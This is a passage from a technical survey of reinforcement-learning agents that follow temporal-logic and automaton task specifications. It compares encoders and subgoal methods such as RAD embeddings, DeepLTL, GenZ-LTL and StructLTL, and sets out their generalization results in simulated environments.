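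Programs that compare formulas can avoid the problem by checking whether they mean the same thing. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) counts an English-to-LTL translation as correct if Spot finds it equivalent to the reference formula. An encoder instead needs a single standard form for each task, which finite automata have. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that minimizing any deterministic automaton for a given task gives the same result, up to the names of its states.

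Another option is to keep the tree and change how the encoder learns. In LTL2Action, the encoder improves only through corrections passed back from the policy. Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat the encoder as a policy of its own, whose action is to choose a vector for the formula, and train it directly on reward. They stabilize the training with a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states x and y behave:

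d(x, y) = max over actions a of [ (1 − c) · |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + c · W(P(x, a), P(y, a)) ]

R is the reward, P is the distribution of next states, and c is a weight between 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. If a state includes the remaining formula, two states with the same place and equivalent formulas should have distance 0, however the formulas are written, because every action earns the same reward and leads to equivalent remaining formulas. Zhang and colleagues report success rates 15% to 45% higher than those of most existing methods on unseen manipulation tasks.

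### Deadlines and distances

LTL has no deadlines, and its propositions are either true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits to LTL's operators and builds its basic statements from numerical thresholds. For example, F[0,20] G[0,5] (distance to coffee machine ≤ 1) requires the robot to get within one metre of the machine in the first 20 seconds and stay there for five seconds.

An encoder for STL must therefore represent numbers as well as symbols. *TeLoGraF* (Meng and Fan, 2025) again uses the syntax tree with edges from child to parent, but describes each node by eight numbers: the type of operator or proposition, a start and an end time, an object's three coordinates and radius, and a marker for the left child of an "until". The radius serves as the distance threshold. Only "until" distinguishes left from right, so "A and B" and "B and A" get the same vector. The final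 vector combines all the nodes, not just the root.

TeLoGraF learns from demonstrations instead of rewards. It generates a complete trajectory at once by gradually transforming random noise, so it does not need to progress the formula. For each of five simulated robots, Meng and Fan generated 40,000 specifications from four templates and held out 20% for testing. Graph and sequence encoders all came close to 100% on the training specifications. The graph encoders did better on new specifications, but still much worse than on the training ones. With a simulated car, TeLoGraF satisfied 97% of the training specifications and 45% of the new ones, even though it kept the best of 1,024 trajectories for each.

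Meng and Fan argue that a graph network can tell any two different syntax trees apart. This helps when the trees describe different tasks, but the network can also treat two formulas for the same task differently. They tested this by repeating parts of a formula without changing its meaning, such as by changing "A and B" to "A and B and B". With every encoder, the number of specifications satisfied fell as repetitions increased, though it fell less with graph encoders than with sequence encoders.

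## What changes when the agent reads an automaton instead of a formula?

An encoder that reads formulas has to learn what operators such as "until" mean, but one that reads automata does not. The program that translates the formula into an automaton converts these operators into transitions between states, each labeled with the event that triggers it.

Automata also avoid the problem that one task can have many syntax trees. Minimization deletes unreachable states and merges states from which the same continuations succeed. The five-node and eight-node syntax trees for "coffee, then office" both lead to the same three-state automaton.

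With an automaton, progress on a task is a move from one state to another. When the robot has its coffee, a program makes "has coffee" the new starting state and minimizes the automaton again, which deletes the old starting state and leaves three states. The mail task leaves the same three states once the robot has the mail, so a program can recognize that what remains of the two tasks is the same.

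Finite automata can also express some tasks that LTL on finite traces cannot. Yalcinkaya and colleagues give the example of toggling a light switch an even number of times.

An automaton can be much larger than the equivalent formula. "Visit ten rooms in any order" is a formula of 29 symbols, but its smallest deterministic automaton has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each set of rooms the robot may have visited. A graph neural network would have to process all 1,024 states at every step.

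### Keeping the machines separate

Some systems give the policy only a path extracted from the automaton. Yalcinkaya and colleagues give it the whole task as a set of small deterministic automata that must all accept. The ten-room task becomes ten automata with two states each, 20 states in total. Their method leaves out "or" and "not" between automata, which they consider straightforward extensions.

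To build the encoder's input, a program turns every transition into its own node, labelled with the events that trigger it. It reverses all arrows so that information flows from later states to earlier ones, and adds a loop from each node to itself. It then connects the starting state of each machine to a single "AND" node. The graph for the coffee task has four state nodes, four transition nodes and the "AND" node, if we leave out events that change nothing.

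The encoder is a graph attention network. LTL2Action's encoder has a separate weight matrix for each type of edge, while this one learns how much attention each node v should pay to each neighbour u:

h′_v = Σ_u α_vu · W₁h_u, where α_vu = softmax_u( a · LeakyReLU(W₂h_v + W₁h_u) )

Here h_v is the vector of node v, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and a is a learned vector. LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers, and the softmax makes the attention weights of each node's neighbours sum to 1. After eight updates, the "AND" node's vector of 32 numbers represents the task.

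Information moves back one step of the task every two updates, first to the transition node and then to the state before it. The "AND" node therefore receives the first goal of a chain after two updates and the fourth after eight. Two chains with the same first four steps get identical vectors even if their fifth goals differ. As with LTL2Action, the fifth goal comes into range as the agent makes progress, but the agent cannot plan its first moves around it.

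### Reach-avoid derived automata

Like Vaezipoor and colleagues, Yalcinkaya and colleagues pre-train the encoder in an environment without physics. But they wanted one encoder for all tasks, not a new one for each task distribution, and this requires a broad distribution over automata. There are infinitely many automata and no neutral way to sample them, so the researchers designed a distribution called "reach-avoid derived" (RAD). The sampler works as follows:

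1. Draw the number of machines from a geometric distribution, with a maximum of five. Small numbers are the most likely.
2. For each machine, draw a length in the same way, with a maximum of ten states, and build a chain. In every state of the chain, one random event advances the task and another ruins it. Each remaining event does nothing with probability 0.9, and otherwise advances or ruins the task with equal probability.
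3. Mutate the chain several times by redirecting a random transition to a random state. After each mutation, make acceptance permanent, minimize the machine, and undo the mutation if the task has become trivial.

Mutations create shortcuts, detours and ways back. One possible result is the task "reach 1 while avoiding 2, but if you touch 3 first, you must also reach 4".

There is reason to expect transfer, though no proof, because every path to acceptance in a deterministic automaton is a sequence of reach-avoid problems. To move from state q to state q′, the agent must produce an event that leads to q′ and avoid events that lead anywhere else. The chains train the agent on such sequences, and the mutations add the choice between paths.

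### What the 2024 experiments found

In LetterWorld, policies with a pre-trained, frozen encoder satisfied over 95% of RAD tasks in about five steps on average. Policies without pre-training barely learned. Freezing the encoder gave slightly better results than continuing to train it and cut training time in ZoneEnv from about 120 hours to 70.

The encoder also worked on larger tasks. In the environment without physics, it succeeded on nearly 100% of tasks with ten one-goal machines, twice the maximum in training. In LetterWorld, the full policy satisfied more than 90% of reach-avoid chains with up to ten goals. Another policy, trained only on sets of one-goal machines but using an encoder that had been trained on longer ones, still satisfied about 90% of RAD tasks. In ZoneEnv, the policy handled ten short machines at once but did poorly on chains of five or more goals, perhaps because it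 ran out of time.

On larger versions of LTL2Action's task types, the RAD policy matched, and sometimes outperformed, LTL2Action policies trained on those types. This does not show that automata are better inputs than formulas, because the RAD policy also had a different pre-training distribution and an attention network. The network alone makes a difference, since success on the ten one-goal machines fell from nearly 100% to about 80% when Yalcinkaya and colleagues gave automata to a relational network like LTL2Action's.

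### Giving different tasks different vectors

The 2024 method does not ensure that different tasks get different vectors. In *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) set out to guarantee this. They consider a finite set D of automata, each with at most n states, in which success and failure are permanent. D must be closed under progress, meaning that moving an automaton to a new state and minimizing it always gives a member of D. They seek an encoder φ such that, for every environment and labelling function, the best policy that reads the vector φ(A) is as good as the best policy that reads the automaton A itself.

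Their first theorem concerns policies that read the automaton directly. It uses a standard notion called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A learning algorithm has this property if, with probability at least 1 − p, the number of steps on which its current policy is more than ε worse than optimal is at most

f(|S|, |A|, 1/ε, 1/p, 1/(1 − γ))

where f is a polynomial, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of environment states and actions. The theorem says that any such algorithm also works when the task is an automaton from D, with |S| replaced by |S| · |D|. The proof is short, because pairs of environment state and automaton form an ordinary finite Markov decision process.

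The bound is of little practical use because |D| can be enormous. An automaton with ten states, two of them final, over LetterWorld's 12 letters has a transition table with 96 free entries and ten options for each. Even after removing duplicates, more than 10⁹⁰ automata remain. The bound also requires a finite number of environment states, so it doesn't apply to ZoneEnv.

The second part concerns the encoder and relies on bisimulation. Two automata are bisimilar if no sequence of events can expose a difference between them, which means that they represent the same task. The distance between automata A and B is the solution of

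d(A, B) = max over events e of [ |R(A, e) − R(B, e)| + γ · d(A/e, B/e) ]

A/e is what remains of A after event e, and R is 1 if e completes the task, −1 if e makes the task impossible to complete, and 0 otherwise. This is a version of the metric that Zhang and colleagues later applied to formulas. It needs no Wasserstein distance, because each event leads to exactly one automaton.

Suppose a variant of the coffee task permits plants once the robot has coffee. The event "coffee" earns 0 in both tasks. If "plant" follows, the original task fails with −1 and the variant continues with 0, so the distance between the two tasks is at least γ. In general, this lower bound is smaller the later a difference can first appear, but only automata for the same task have distance 0.

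The encoder learns from pairs of automata. A second network chooses events that distinguish the two, and training adjusts the encoder until the distance between their unit-length vectors matches the right-hand side of the equation. Yalcinkaya and colleagues prove that if this training reaches its optimum, two automata get the same vector exactly when they represent the same task, so a policy that reads the vectors loses no information about the task.

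### What the theorem leaves open

The proof assumes that the network has enough capacity and that training finds the exact optimum. The researchers acknowledge that PPO, the algorithm they use, does not guarantee finding it. The encoder also cannot satisfy the equation exactly as written. With γ = 0.9, the equation puts "always accept" and "always fail" at a distance of 20, but the encoder's vectors have length 1, so they are never more than 2 apart. The conclusion about policies requires only that different tasks get different vectors, which experiments can test directly.

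Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained on RAD automata with up to ten states and sampled test automata with up to 20. They found no two different tasks whose vectors agreed to within 10⁻⁸. This test is weaker for long tasks, because random automata usually differ in their first few transitions. A random sample therefore contains few pairs that differ only near the end, which are the hardest to separate. On reach-avoid tasks with three to six states, policies also learned better with the new vectors than with those from 2024.

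The guarantee also concerns discounted reward, not the probability of success. Discounting avoids a limit on what can be learned. As the paper notes, Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in 2021 that an optimal policy for an LTL formula is PAC-learnable only if the formula can always be checked within a fixed number of steps. Even "eventually coffee" fails that condition, because the coffee may come arbitrarily late.

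The most important limitation for zero-shot use is that the theorem compares only the best possible policies over D. It does not establish how a trained policy will behave on an automaton absent from its training. A distinct vector for that automaton makes the right behaviour possible, but the policy network may still fail to produce it.

### Teams of agents

*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to teams in which each agent has its own automaton. Every agent reads the vectors of all the remaining tasks, so it can tell when a teammate needs help. The team earns its reward only when all tasks are complete, so each agent also receives a bonus for its own task, designed not to change which policy is optimal. Without this bonus, no version learned well.

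The test environment is a grid where agents must stand on buttons to open doors for each other. The agents learned to hold doors open, and an agent with no task of its own opened a door to give its teammate a shorter route. Pre-trained vectors mattered more in larger teams. On RAD tasks in one layout, teams of two succeeded 82% of the time with pre-trained vectors and 86% with an encoder trained from scratch. In a similar layout, teams of four succeeded 74% of the time with the vectors and 57% with the encoder trained from scratch. The policies had trained on automata with at most five states and struggled with larger ones. When the limit rose to ten, the four-agent team's success on simple sequences of goals fell from 75% to 48%.

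### More compact machines

The published RAD encoder accepts automata with at most ten states. Balakrishnan, Trivedi and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Tensorized Automata*, try to get past this limit with alternating automata, where an event can lead to an "and"/"or" combination of states. In the worst case, a deterministic automaton for the same task is doubly exponentially larger. Their system has 16 slots that each hold a set of obligations, and the agent must meet all the obligations in at least one active slot. Since each slot is either active or inactive, 16 slots can distinguish up to 65,536 stages of a task.

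This helps with alternatives more than with conjunctions. The ten-room task would still need 1,024 slots, one for each set of rooms left to visit. When Balakrishnan and colleagues joined pairs of automata with "and", all 30 combinations were exact when the product of the two sizes was at most 16, but only 6 of 30 were exact above that limit.

In a small grid room that the agent sees only part of, the system completed 77% of tasks with several events, while a policy given no task completed 62%. It reached 99% on tasks whose smallest deterministic automata have 33 to 128 states, but there were only four such tasks. In LetterWorld it satisfied 70% of tasks, compared with 87% for RAD vectors.

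### Why endless tasks need a different kind of automaton

A finite automaton accepts or rejects a run based on its final state, so it can't evaluate a run that never ends. In the patrol task "always eventually mail", for example, no finite history brings the agent closer to success or failure, and minimization therefore merges all histories into one state. The resulting automaton accepts either every run or none, which doesn't capture the task.

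A Büchi automaton for the patrol needs only two states, "at mail" and "elsewhere", with the first accepting. But Büchi automata have no unique smallest form, so equivalent tasks no longer reduce to the same machine. Some tasks, such as "eventually always yellow", also require the automaton to guess when the final phase begins. Systems that use such automata turn this guess into an extra action for the agent.

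Abate and colleagues combine the two kinds of input by labelling each automaton state with formulas. One formula records what remains of the whole task, as in LTL2Action. For the patrol, this formula never changes, so a second formula, "eventually mail", tracks the current round. When the robot reaches the mail room, the second formula becomes "true", which counts as a visit to an accepting state, and then resets. The policy reads these labels. A program constructs each state only when the robot reaches it, so the agent never needs the whole automaton.

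## Should the agent see the whole plan or only the next subgoal?

A policy can follow an automaton without reading all of it, because a program can search the automaton for a path to success and give the policy only the steps on that path, such as "reach coffee, avoid plants". Researchers disagree about how many of those steps the policy needs. A policy that receives only the next step has less to learn, but it is myopic: it chooses how to reach the current subgoal without regard to later ones.

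### From an automaton to subgoals

A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, so a run that visits accepting states infinitely often must return to one of them. The program therefore needs a path that leads into a cycle containing an accepting state. Jackermeier and Abate find such paths by depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. From the current automaton state, the search tries every set of propositions that could be true next. It records the states on its path and the position of the last accepting one. When it returns to a state already on the path, it has closed a cycle, and it keeps the path only if that cycle contains an accepting state.

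In the coffee task, "done" is the accepting state, and it loops to itself forever. The search meets five branches:

| Branch | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Start → Start | discarded |
| Start → Failed → Failed | discarded |
| Start → Has coffee → Has coffee | discarded |
| Start → Has coffee → Failed → Failed | discarded |
| Start → Has coffee → Done → Done | kept |

The program then turns each step of the path into a reach-avoid subgoal. Let an assignment a be the set of propositions true at one moment. For a step from state qᵢ to state qᵢ₊₁, the assignments to reach and to avoid are

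Aᵢ⁺ = {a : δ(qᵢ, a) = qᵢ₊₁}

Aᵢ⁻ = {a : δ(qᵢ, a) is neither qᵢ nor qᵢ₊₁}

The coffee task becomes "reach coffee, avoid plant", then "reach office, avoid plant", and after that anything is allowed. A search from the state "has coffee" returns only the office step. If the user would also accept tea, the first reach set contains both {coffee} and {tea}. For a patrol between the mail room and the office, the path ends in a loop, so the subgoals alternate forever.

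An automaton can have far more paths than states. "Visit ten rooms in any order" has 1,024 automaton states but 3,628,800 paths, one for each order. Building the Büchi automaton can also be infeasible, since in the worst case its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The program does this work once per task, before the robot moves. In tests by Jackermeier and colleagues, building the automaton took about 0.4 seconds, while each policy decision took 0.0002 seconds.

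Four systems use this kind of search but pass different information to the policy:

| System | Input to the policy | Choice of path | Things to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL (2023) | one proposition | graph search | considered only while moving |
| DeepLTL (2024) | the path, as sets of assignments | learned value of the path | penalty |
| GenZ-LTL (2025) | one reach-avoid subgoal | learned values of the next subgoal | hard constraint |
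| StructLTL (2026) | the path, as Boolean formulas | learned value of the path | penalty |

### GCRL-LTL

Qiu, Mao and Zhu (2023), in *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives*, use goal-conditioned reinforcement learning to train one policy for many goals, each of which is to make a single proposition true. For a new formula, a weighted graph search over the automaton selects a sequence of propositions, and the policy pursues them one by one. In one example, a simulated robot must enter either of two rooms and then a third. The search picks one of the two routes, and the policy handles each leg separately. Their method was the first for unseen formulas that also covered endless tasks.

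Jackermeier and Abate object that the search ignores what the robot must avoid. They tested this in ZoneEnv, the plane with coloured zones, on the task "avoid blue until you reach green or yellow, and also visit magenta". They arranged the zones so that yellow was the safe choice. GCRL-LTL headed for green and succeeded in 9.2% of attempts, compared with 50.2% for LTL2Action and 79.6% for DeepLTL. The layout was adversarial, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. A planner can also avoid this failure without looking beyond the next subgoal, by comparing how dangerous the candidate subgoals are.

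### DeepLTL

DeepLTL gives the policy the whole path. Training uses no formulas; instead, a program generates a random sequence of reach-avoid subgoals at the start of each episode. The agent receives 1 for completing the sequence, −1 for making a forbidden assignment true, and 0 otherwise. It learns with PPO.

The encoder first turns each set of assignments A into a vector:

e_A = ρ( Σ φ(a) ), summed over the assignments a in A

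Here φ(a) is a learned vector for each assignment and ρ is a small network. Because the vectors are added, their order makes no difference. The encoder joins the reach and avoid vectors of each step, and a GRU processes the steps from last to first, so the most urgent step comes last. Because the path is endless, the program repeats its loop only a fixed number of times. Jackermeier and Abate also tried a transformer in place of the GRU. It had over five times as many parameters but did worse on all six ZoneEnv tasks, and on one, success fell from 91% to 46%.

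A curriculum makes the training sequences gradually harder. In LetterWorld, the first stage has one letter to reach and one to avoid. When the agent succeeds 95% of the time, it moves to the next stage, which allows up to two of each. Later stages have two steps and then three, with up to three letters to avoid at each step. In ZoneEnv, the agent first learns sequences of up to two zones with nothing to avoid. Later stages add zones to avoid, then larger sets of zones and tasks that require staying in a zone.

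To perform a new task, the program runs the search from the current automaton state and uses the learned value function to estimate how well the policy would do on each path from the robot's current position. The policy follows the path with the highest value until the automaton changes state, and then the program chooses again. Training gives 1 for success and −1 for a violation, so an accurate value estimate is a lower bound on the discounted probability of completing the path.

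The agent can therefore account for later steps both when choosing a path and when moving within each step. In the earlier example with two coffee machines, a policy that receives "coffee, then office" can learn to skip the nearer machine and use the one that allows a faster delivery. A policy that receives only "coffee" has no basis for doing so.

The avoid sets defined above can be too strict. Suppose the robot must visit the mail room and the coffee machine in either order, and the program has chosen the mail room first. Reaching the coffee machine would be useful progress, but the definition forbids it because it leads to a different automaton state. DeepLTL therefore keeps an assignment in the avoid set only if the resulting state lowers the estimated value by at least 0.4.

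In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL completed six complex tasks in 23% to 42% fewer steps than GCRL-LTL. On two tasks with 15 and 19 automaton states, it succeeded 92% and 94% of the time, compared with 65% and 66% for a policy using RAD embeddings, which encode the whole automaton. On smaller automata, the two had similar success rates, but DeepLTL took about a third fewer steps. DeepLTL may have done better because a path is a simpler input than a large automaton, but the two policies also trained on different tasks.

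### GenZ-LTL

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) returns to a myopic policy, which sees only the next subgoal. Its method, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy one assignment to reach and a set of assignments to avoid. The avoid set contains only assignments that would take the agent off every successful path, so visiting the coffee machine before the mail room is allowed. Training needs no curriculum. A program draws a random subgoal, then another each time the agent succeeds, until a violation or the time limit ends the episode.

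The argument for showing the policy only the next subgoal is that it can practise every subgoal it will receive. With four colours that never overlap, each colour to reach can be paired with 8 sets of other colours to avoid, which makes 32 subgoals. There are over 33 million sequences of five subgoals, and a test formula can always require a longer sequence than training did. Guo and colleagues add that looking ahead helps little if the robot cannot yet observe the later goals. When they let agents see only half of the environment, GenZ-LTL did better than DeepLTL.

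Their second change concerns safety. A penalty of 1 does not always make the careful route better. In the earlier coffee example, the risky shortcut had a value of 0.67 and the careful route 0.55. The shortcut hits a plant one time in ten, so the penalty lowers its value by at most 0.1, to 0.57, which is still higher than the careful route's.

GenZ-LTL instead learns two value functions. V_r is the usual expected reward for reaching the subgoal. V_h is the worst safety signal on the route, where the signal h is 1 in a forbidden state and −1 elsewhere:

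V_h(s) = max over future times t of h(s_t)

Because V_h takes a maximum rather than a sum, a single violation makes it positive, however quickly the robot then reaches its goal. The policy must maximize V_r subject to V_h ≤ 0 wherever a safe route exists, and minimize V_h where a violation is unavoidable. Training approximates this reachability constraint, a tool from control theory, with a learned weight λ(s) that sets how much safety counts against reward in each state. The program picks the available subgoal with the highest V_r − λV_h, so it can detect a dangerous one before the robot sets out.

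The third change, observation reduction, removes the names of places from the policy's input. A ZoneEnv robot normally has a separate lidar reading for each colour. GenZ-LTL replaces these with two readings, one for the zone to reach and one for everything to avoid. The second reading gives the distance to the nearest forbidden zone in each direction, whatever its colour. In the office example, the first leg of the coffee task would use a map showing coffee machines to reach and plants to avoid. On the second leg, the map would show the office as the place to reach instead of the coffee machines. The policy solves the same problem both times, and it can handle a colour that was absent from training.

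This reduction requires the robot's observation to divide into a part unrelated to propositions, such as speed, and a separate part for each assignment. The sensors for these separate parts must work in the same way, up to a known transformation such as a rotation. Someone must also write a rule by hand that merges the readings for the assignments to avoid and keeps the relevant information. Without the reduction, the policy needs a list of bits to identify the subgoal. Guo and colleagues use n + 2ⁿ bits for n propositions, or 20 for four propositions and 1,034 for ten.

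Finally, GenZ-LTL gives up on subgoals that take too long. The time limit is somewhat longer than the slowest subgoal took at the end of training. Suppose the task is "avoid yellow until you reach magenta or a place that is both blue and green", but the blue and green zones do not overlap. The other agents often got stuck looking for the overlap, while GenZ-LTL timed out and went to magenta. Switching is safe because the robot keeps avoiding yellow during the failed attempt. If no subgoal remains, GenZ-LTL reports failure. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this can be wrong, because an earlier greedy choice may have made a solution unreachable.

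### StructLTL

Jackermeier and colleagues return to the full path in StructLTL, but give the policy a short formula for each step, such as "coffee and not plant". DeepLTL learns a separate vector for each assignment, which becomes unwieldy when many propositions can be true together. If ten events can occur in any combination, that one formula covers 256 assignments.

To build the formula, a program collects the assignments that trigger a transition and applies the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying digital circuits. For example, if a task over propositions a, b, c and d advances on {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} or {a, b, d}, the algorithm returns "a and not c". The formula can be either true or false for assignments that cannot occur in the environment. This freedom often allows a shorter formula, but using it requires a way to identify those assignments. The result is an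 "or" of clauses, each an "and" of propositions or negated propositions.

The encoder follows this structure:

z = f_or( Σᵢ f_and( Σⱼ Π(e_ij) ) )

Here e_ij is the learned vector for the j-th proposition in clause i. Π applies a learned linear map to the vector if the proposition is negated and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The encoder adds the vectors in each clause and passes the sum through a small network, f_and, then adds the resulting clause vectors and passes that sum through a second network, f_or. What the agent learns about "crate" and "region B" separately can thus help it with "crate and region B". When a step offers alternatives, such as coffee or tea, the program makes a separate path for each and uses the value function to choose among them.

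Every step i has a vector zᵢ that joins its reach formula and its avoid formula. The policy acts on the first step, adjusted by an attention mechanism that draws on all the steps:

wᵢ = softmaxᵢ( q · kᵢ / √d − m(i − 1) )

z̃₁ = LayerNorm( z₁ + W Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ )

The query q comes from the first step, and each step has a key kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. All three are learned projections of length d. W is a learned matrix, and LayerNorm rescales the result. The term m(i − 1) reduces the influence of distant steps. In ZoneEnv, where m = 0.5, each step has about 61% of the weight of the one before it if the steps are otherwise equally relevant. In the warehouse environment described below, where m = 5, it has only about 0.7%, so StructLTL relies almost entirely on the first step unless the learned scores overcome the penalty.

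Training is otherwise much like DeepLTL's, with random sequences, a curriculum and the same rewards. The avoid formulas cover only assignments that make the task impossible or undo progress on the path.

### What the success of single subgoals shows

Guo and colleagues report average success rates of 0.98 for GenZ-LTL and 0.87 for DeepLTL on their four hardest ZoneEnv formulas, compared with 0.99 and 0.91 on four easier ones. They attribute DeepLTL's decline to sequences longer than those it trained on. Safety violations explain only part of the gap, because DeepLTL violated the hardest formulas in 3% of runs and simply did not finish in its other failed runs.

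A myopic policy is safe in ZoneEnv because reaching a permitted zone never removes any other zone. A robot that takes its subgoals in an inefficient order needs extra steps, but it can still complete them all if it has enough time. The identical sensors for each colour are equally important because they allow the observation reduction.

GenZ-LTL differs from DeepLTL in several ways, so its higher score does not show that a single subgoal is better than a path. Guo and colleagues tested a version without the observation reduction on short tasks where a forbidden zone lay between the robot and its goal. This version was safer than DeepLTL, and adding the reduction improved it further. They did not test a policy that saw the whole path and also used the reduction and the safety constraint.

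A later comparison by Jackermeier and colleagues suggests that the reduction explains much of GenZ-LTL's advantage. On five zone tasks that need little foresight, mean success was 0.96 for GenZ-LTL, 0.91 for GenZ-LTL without the reduction, 0.92 for DeepLTL and 0.96 for StructLTL. These tasks are short, so they do not test the argument about unfamiliar lengths. However, StructLTL trained on sequences of at most two steps and still handled much longer ones well, so a policy that reads a path can still succeed when the path is long.

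Step counts do not show which approach is better either. Both groups tested the task "reach green before blue, then yellow, and reach blue at some point", with red in place of blue in the later study. In the 2025 experiments, DeepLTL took 328 steps on average and GenZ-LTL took 380. In the 2026 experiments, DeepLTL took 276, StructLTL took 222, and GenZ-LTL took 179 with the reduction and 281 without it. A robot that steers better can finish in fewer steps even if its plan is less efficient.

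The safety constraint helps most clearly with a robot that can fall over. Guo and colleagues replaced the usual robot with a four-legged one with eight controlled joints, and ended the episode whenever it fell headfirst. GenZ-LTL averaged 0.95 on the easier formulas and 0.93 on the harder ones, while DeepLTL scored 0.09 and 0. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the constraint, which treats a fall as a violation and so helps the robot learn to walk, though the observation reduction probably helped too.

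### When an action removes a later goal

Jackermeier and colleagues changed one rule of ZoneEnv. As soon as the robot sets foot in any purple zone, every green zone vanishes and does not return until the next episode. The agents trained under this rule, and three of the test tasks made the order of purple and green matter:

| Task | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
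| Reach green, then yellow without touching red on the way; also reach purple | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Reach green before touching yellow; also reach yellow, purple or red | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Reach all four colours in any order | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The new rule is not in the formulas, so "purple, then green" and "green, then purple" are equally good paths in the automaton for the last task. DeepLTL and StructLTL can learn from experience that the first path has a low value. GenZ-LTL compares only "reach purple" and "reach green", which are both easy. On the simplest such task, "reach purple and reach green", GenZ-LTL succeeded 51% of the time, about as often as an agent that picks the order at random, while DeepLTL succeeded 90% of the time and StructLTL 95%. When the robot had to leave purple until after a chain of three other goals, GenZ-LTL succeeded 13% of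 the time, DeepLTL 47% and StructLTL 81%.

These results occur because an action permitted by the formula can make a later goal impossible. The effect does not need to be common. A door that locks behind the robot would have the same consequence. The timeout does not help because the green zones are gone by the time the robot looks for them. Better sensing does not help either, since GenZ-LTL scored about the same with and without the observation reduction.

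An ablation gives cleaner evidence of the value of looking ahead than the comparison between systems does. Jackermeier and colleagues trained a version of StructLTL that received only the first step of each path, with everything else unchanged. It learned quickly at first but levelled off below the full system. A version that processed the path with a GRU ended up between the two. The ablation shows that foresight helped in an environment designed to require it, but not how often robots face choices that require it elsewhere.

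### When the sensors differ

The observation reduction does not apply in the warehouse test environment, where a robot moves crates and vases between two regions and a door. The robot senses the objects by lidar and receives the directions of the regions separately. The propositions record what the robot is carrying and where it is, and several can be true at once. "Carrying a crate" describes the robot's condition and has no distance reading of its own, so there are no identical sensors to merge, and GenZ-LTL has to use the list of bits.

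Over ten tasks that can be completed, mean success was 0.75 for this version of GenZ-LTL, 0.77 for DeepLTL and 0.93 for StructLTL. Seeing the whole path gave DeepLTL almost no overall advantage. StructLTL's lead more likely comes from its use of Boolean formulas than from seeing the whole path, especially since its attention gives later steps little weight in this environment. When Jackermeier and colleagues replaced the formula encoder with a GRU or a graph network, success dropped.

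The averages conceal large differences between tasks. GenZ-LTL scored highest of the three methods (0.93, compared with 0.80 for StructLTL) on a task that required visiting three places in order and carrying nothing before reaching the first. But it scored only 0.06 on "pick up a crate and do not put it down until you reach region B", where StructLTL scored 0.95. Results also varied considerably between training runs.

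### Endless tasks

All four systems can follow tasks that never end, such as patrols, which the experimenters measure in completed rounds. Jackermeier and Abate found that DeepLTL completed more rounds than GCRL-LTL on all six patrols they tested. In LetterWorld, for example, DeepLTL completed 17.8 rounds, compared with 6.7 for GCRL-LTL.

A myopic policy suits patrols well because an endless path is still a sequence of familiar subgoals. Guo and colleagues ran patrols for ten times the length of a training episode. In ZoneEnv, the robot had to keep returning to blue and green without ever touching yellow or magenta. In runs without a violation, GenZ-LTL averaged 55 rounds, while DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL each averaged 30. The difference in safety was larger, with GenZ-LTL breaking the rule in 7% of runs, compared with 39% for DeepLTL and 37% for GCRL-LTL. Safety matters in patrols because even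 a small risk in each round accumulates when the robot must repeat the round indefinitely.

With the vanishing green zones, Jackermeier and colleagues found that StructLTL did best on seven of eight endless tasks. The exception was a plain patrol of red, green and yellow, where GenZ-LTL completed 4.4 rounds and StructLTL 3.1. In the warehouse, StructLTL did best on nine of ten tasks.

The two groups' results conflict on tasks that require the robot to reach a zone and stay there. In the 2025 tests, GenZ-LTL stayed in a yellow zone for the last 8,136 of 10,000 steps on average, compared with 7,337 for DeepLTL. In the 2026 tests, where the zone was red and the limit was 1,000 steps, StructLTL scored 646, DeepLTL 563 and GenZ-LTL 412. Training may explain GenZ-LTL's lower score in the later tests. DeepLTL and StructLTL are both trained to hold a position, but GenZ-LTL's training always replaces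 a completed subgoal with one that the robot has not yet reached, so it includes no direct practice at staying in place.

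## Which unseen specifications do trained agents handle, and which defeat them?

An agent generalizes systematically if it can recombine what it has learned. For example, if it can follow "reach the coffee machine", "reach the office" and "stay out of the office", it can also follow "stay away from the coffee machine". León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation through Task Temporal Logic and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this ability on instructions with unfamiliar objects and instructions with negation, all written in a restricted temporal logic. A program split each task into subtasks, and a neural network carried them out one at a time. The study found that generalization depended on the design of the network's convolutional layers, which process images. A 2022 follow-up, *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This*, gave the network an internal representation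 of its current goal, which improved its results on unfamiliar instructions.

A specification can be new in several other ways:

| What is new | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of propositions | coffee, then office | mail, then office |
| Length | two goals | five goals |
| Depth of nesting | F coffee and F mail | F (coffee and F (mail and F office)) |
| Size of a conjunction | be in region A with a crate | be in region A with a crate and a vase |
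| Size of a disjunction | reach coffee or tea | reach coffee, tea, juice or water |
| The propositions themselves | reach a red zone | reach an orange zone |
| Place in a numbered family | move blocks 1 and 3 | move block 2 |

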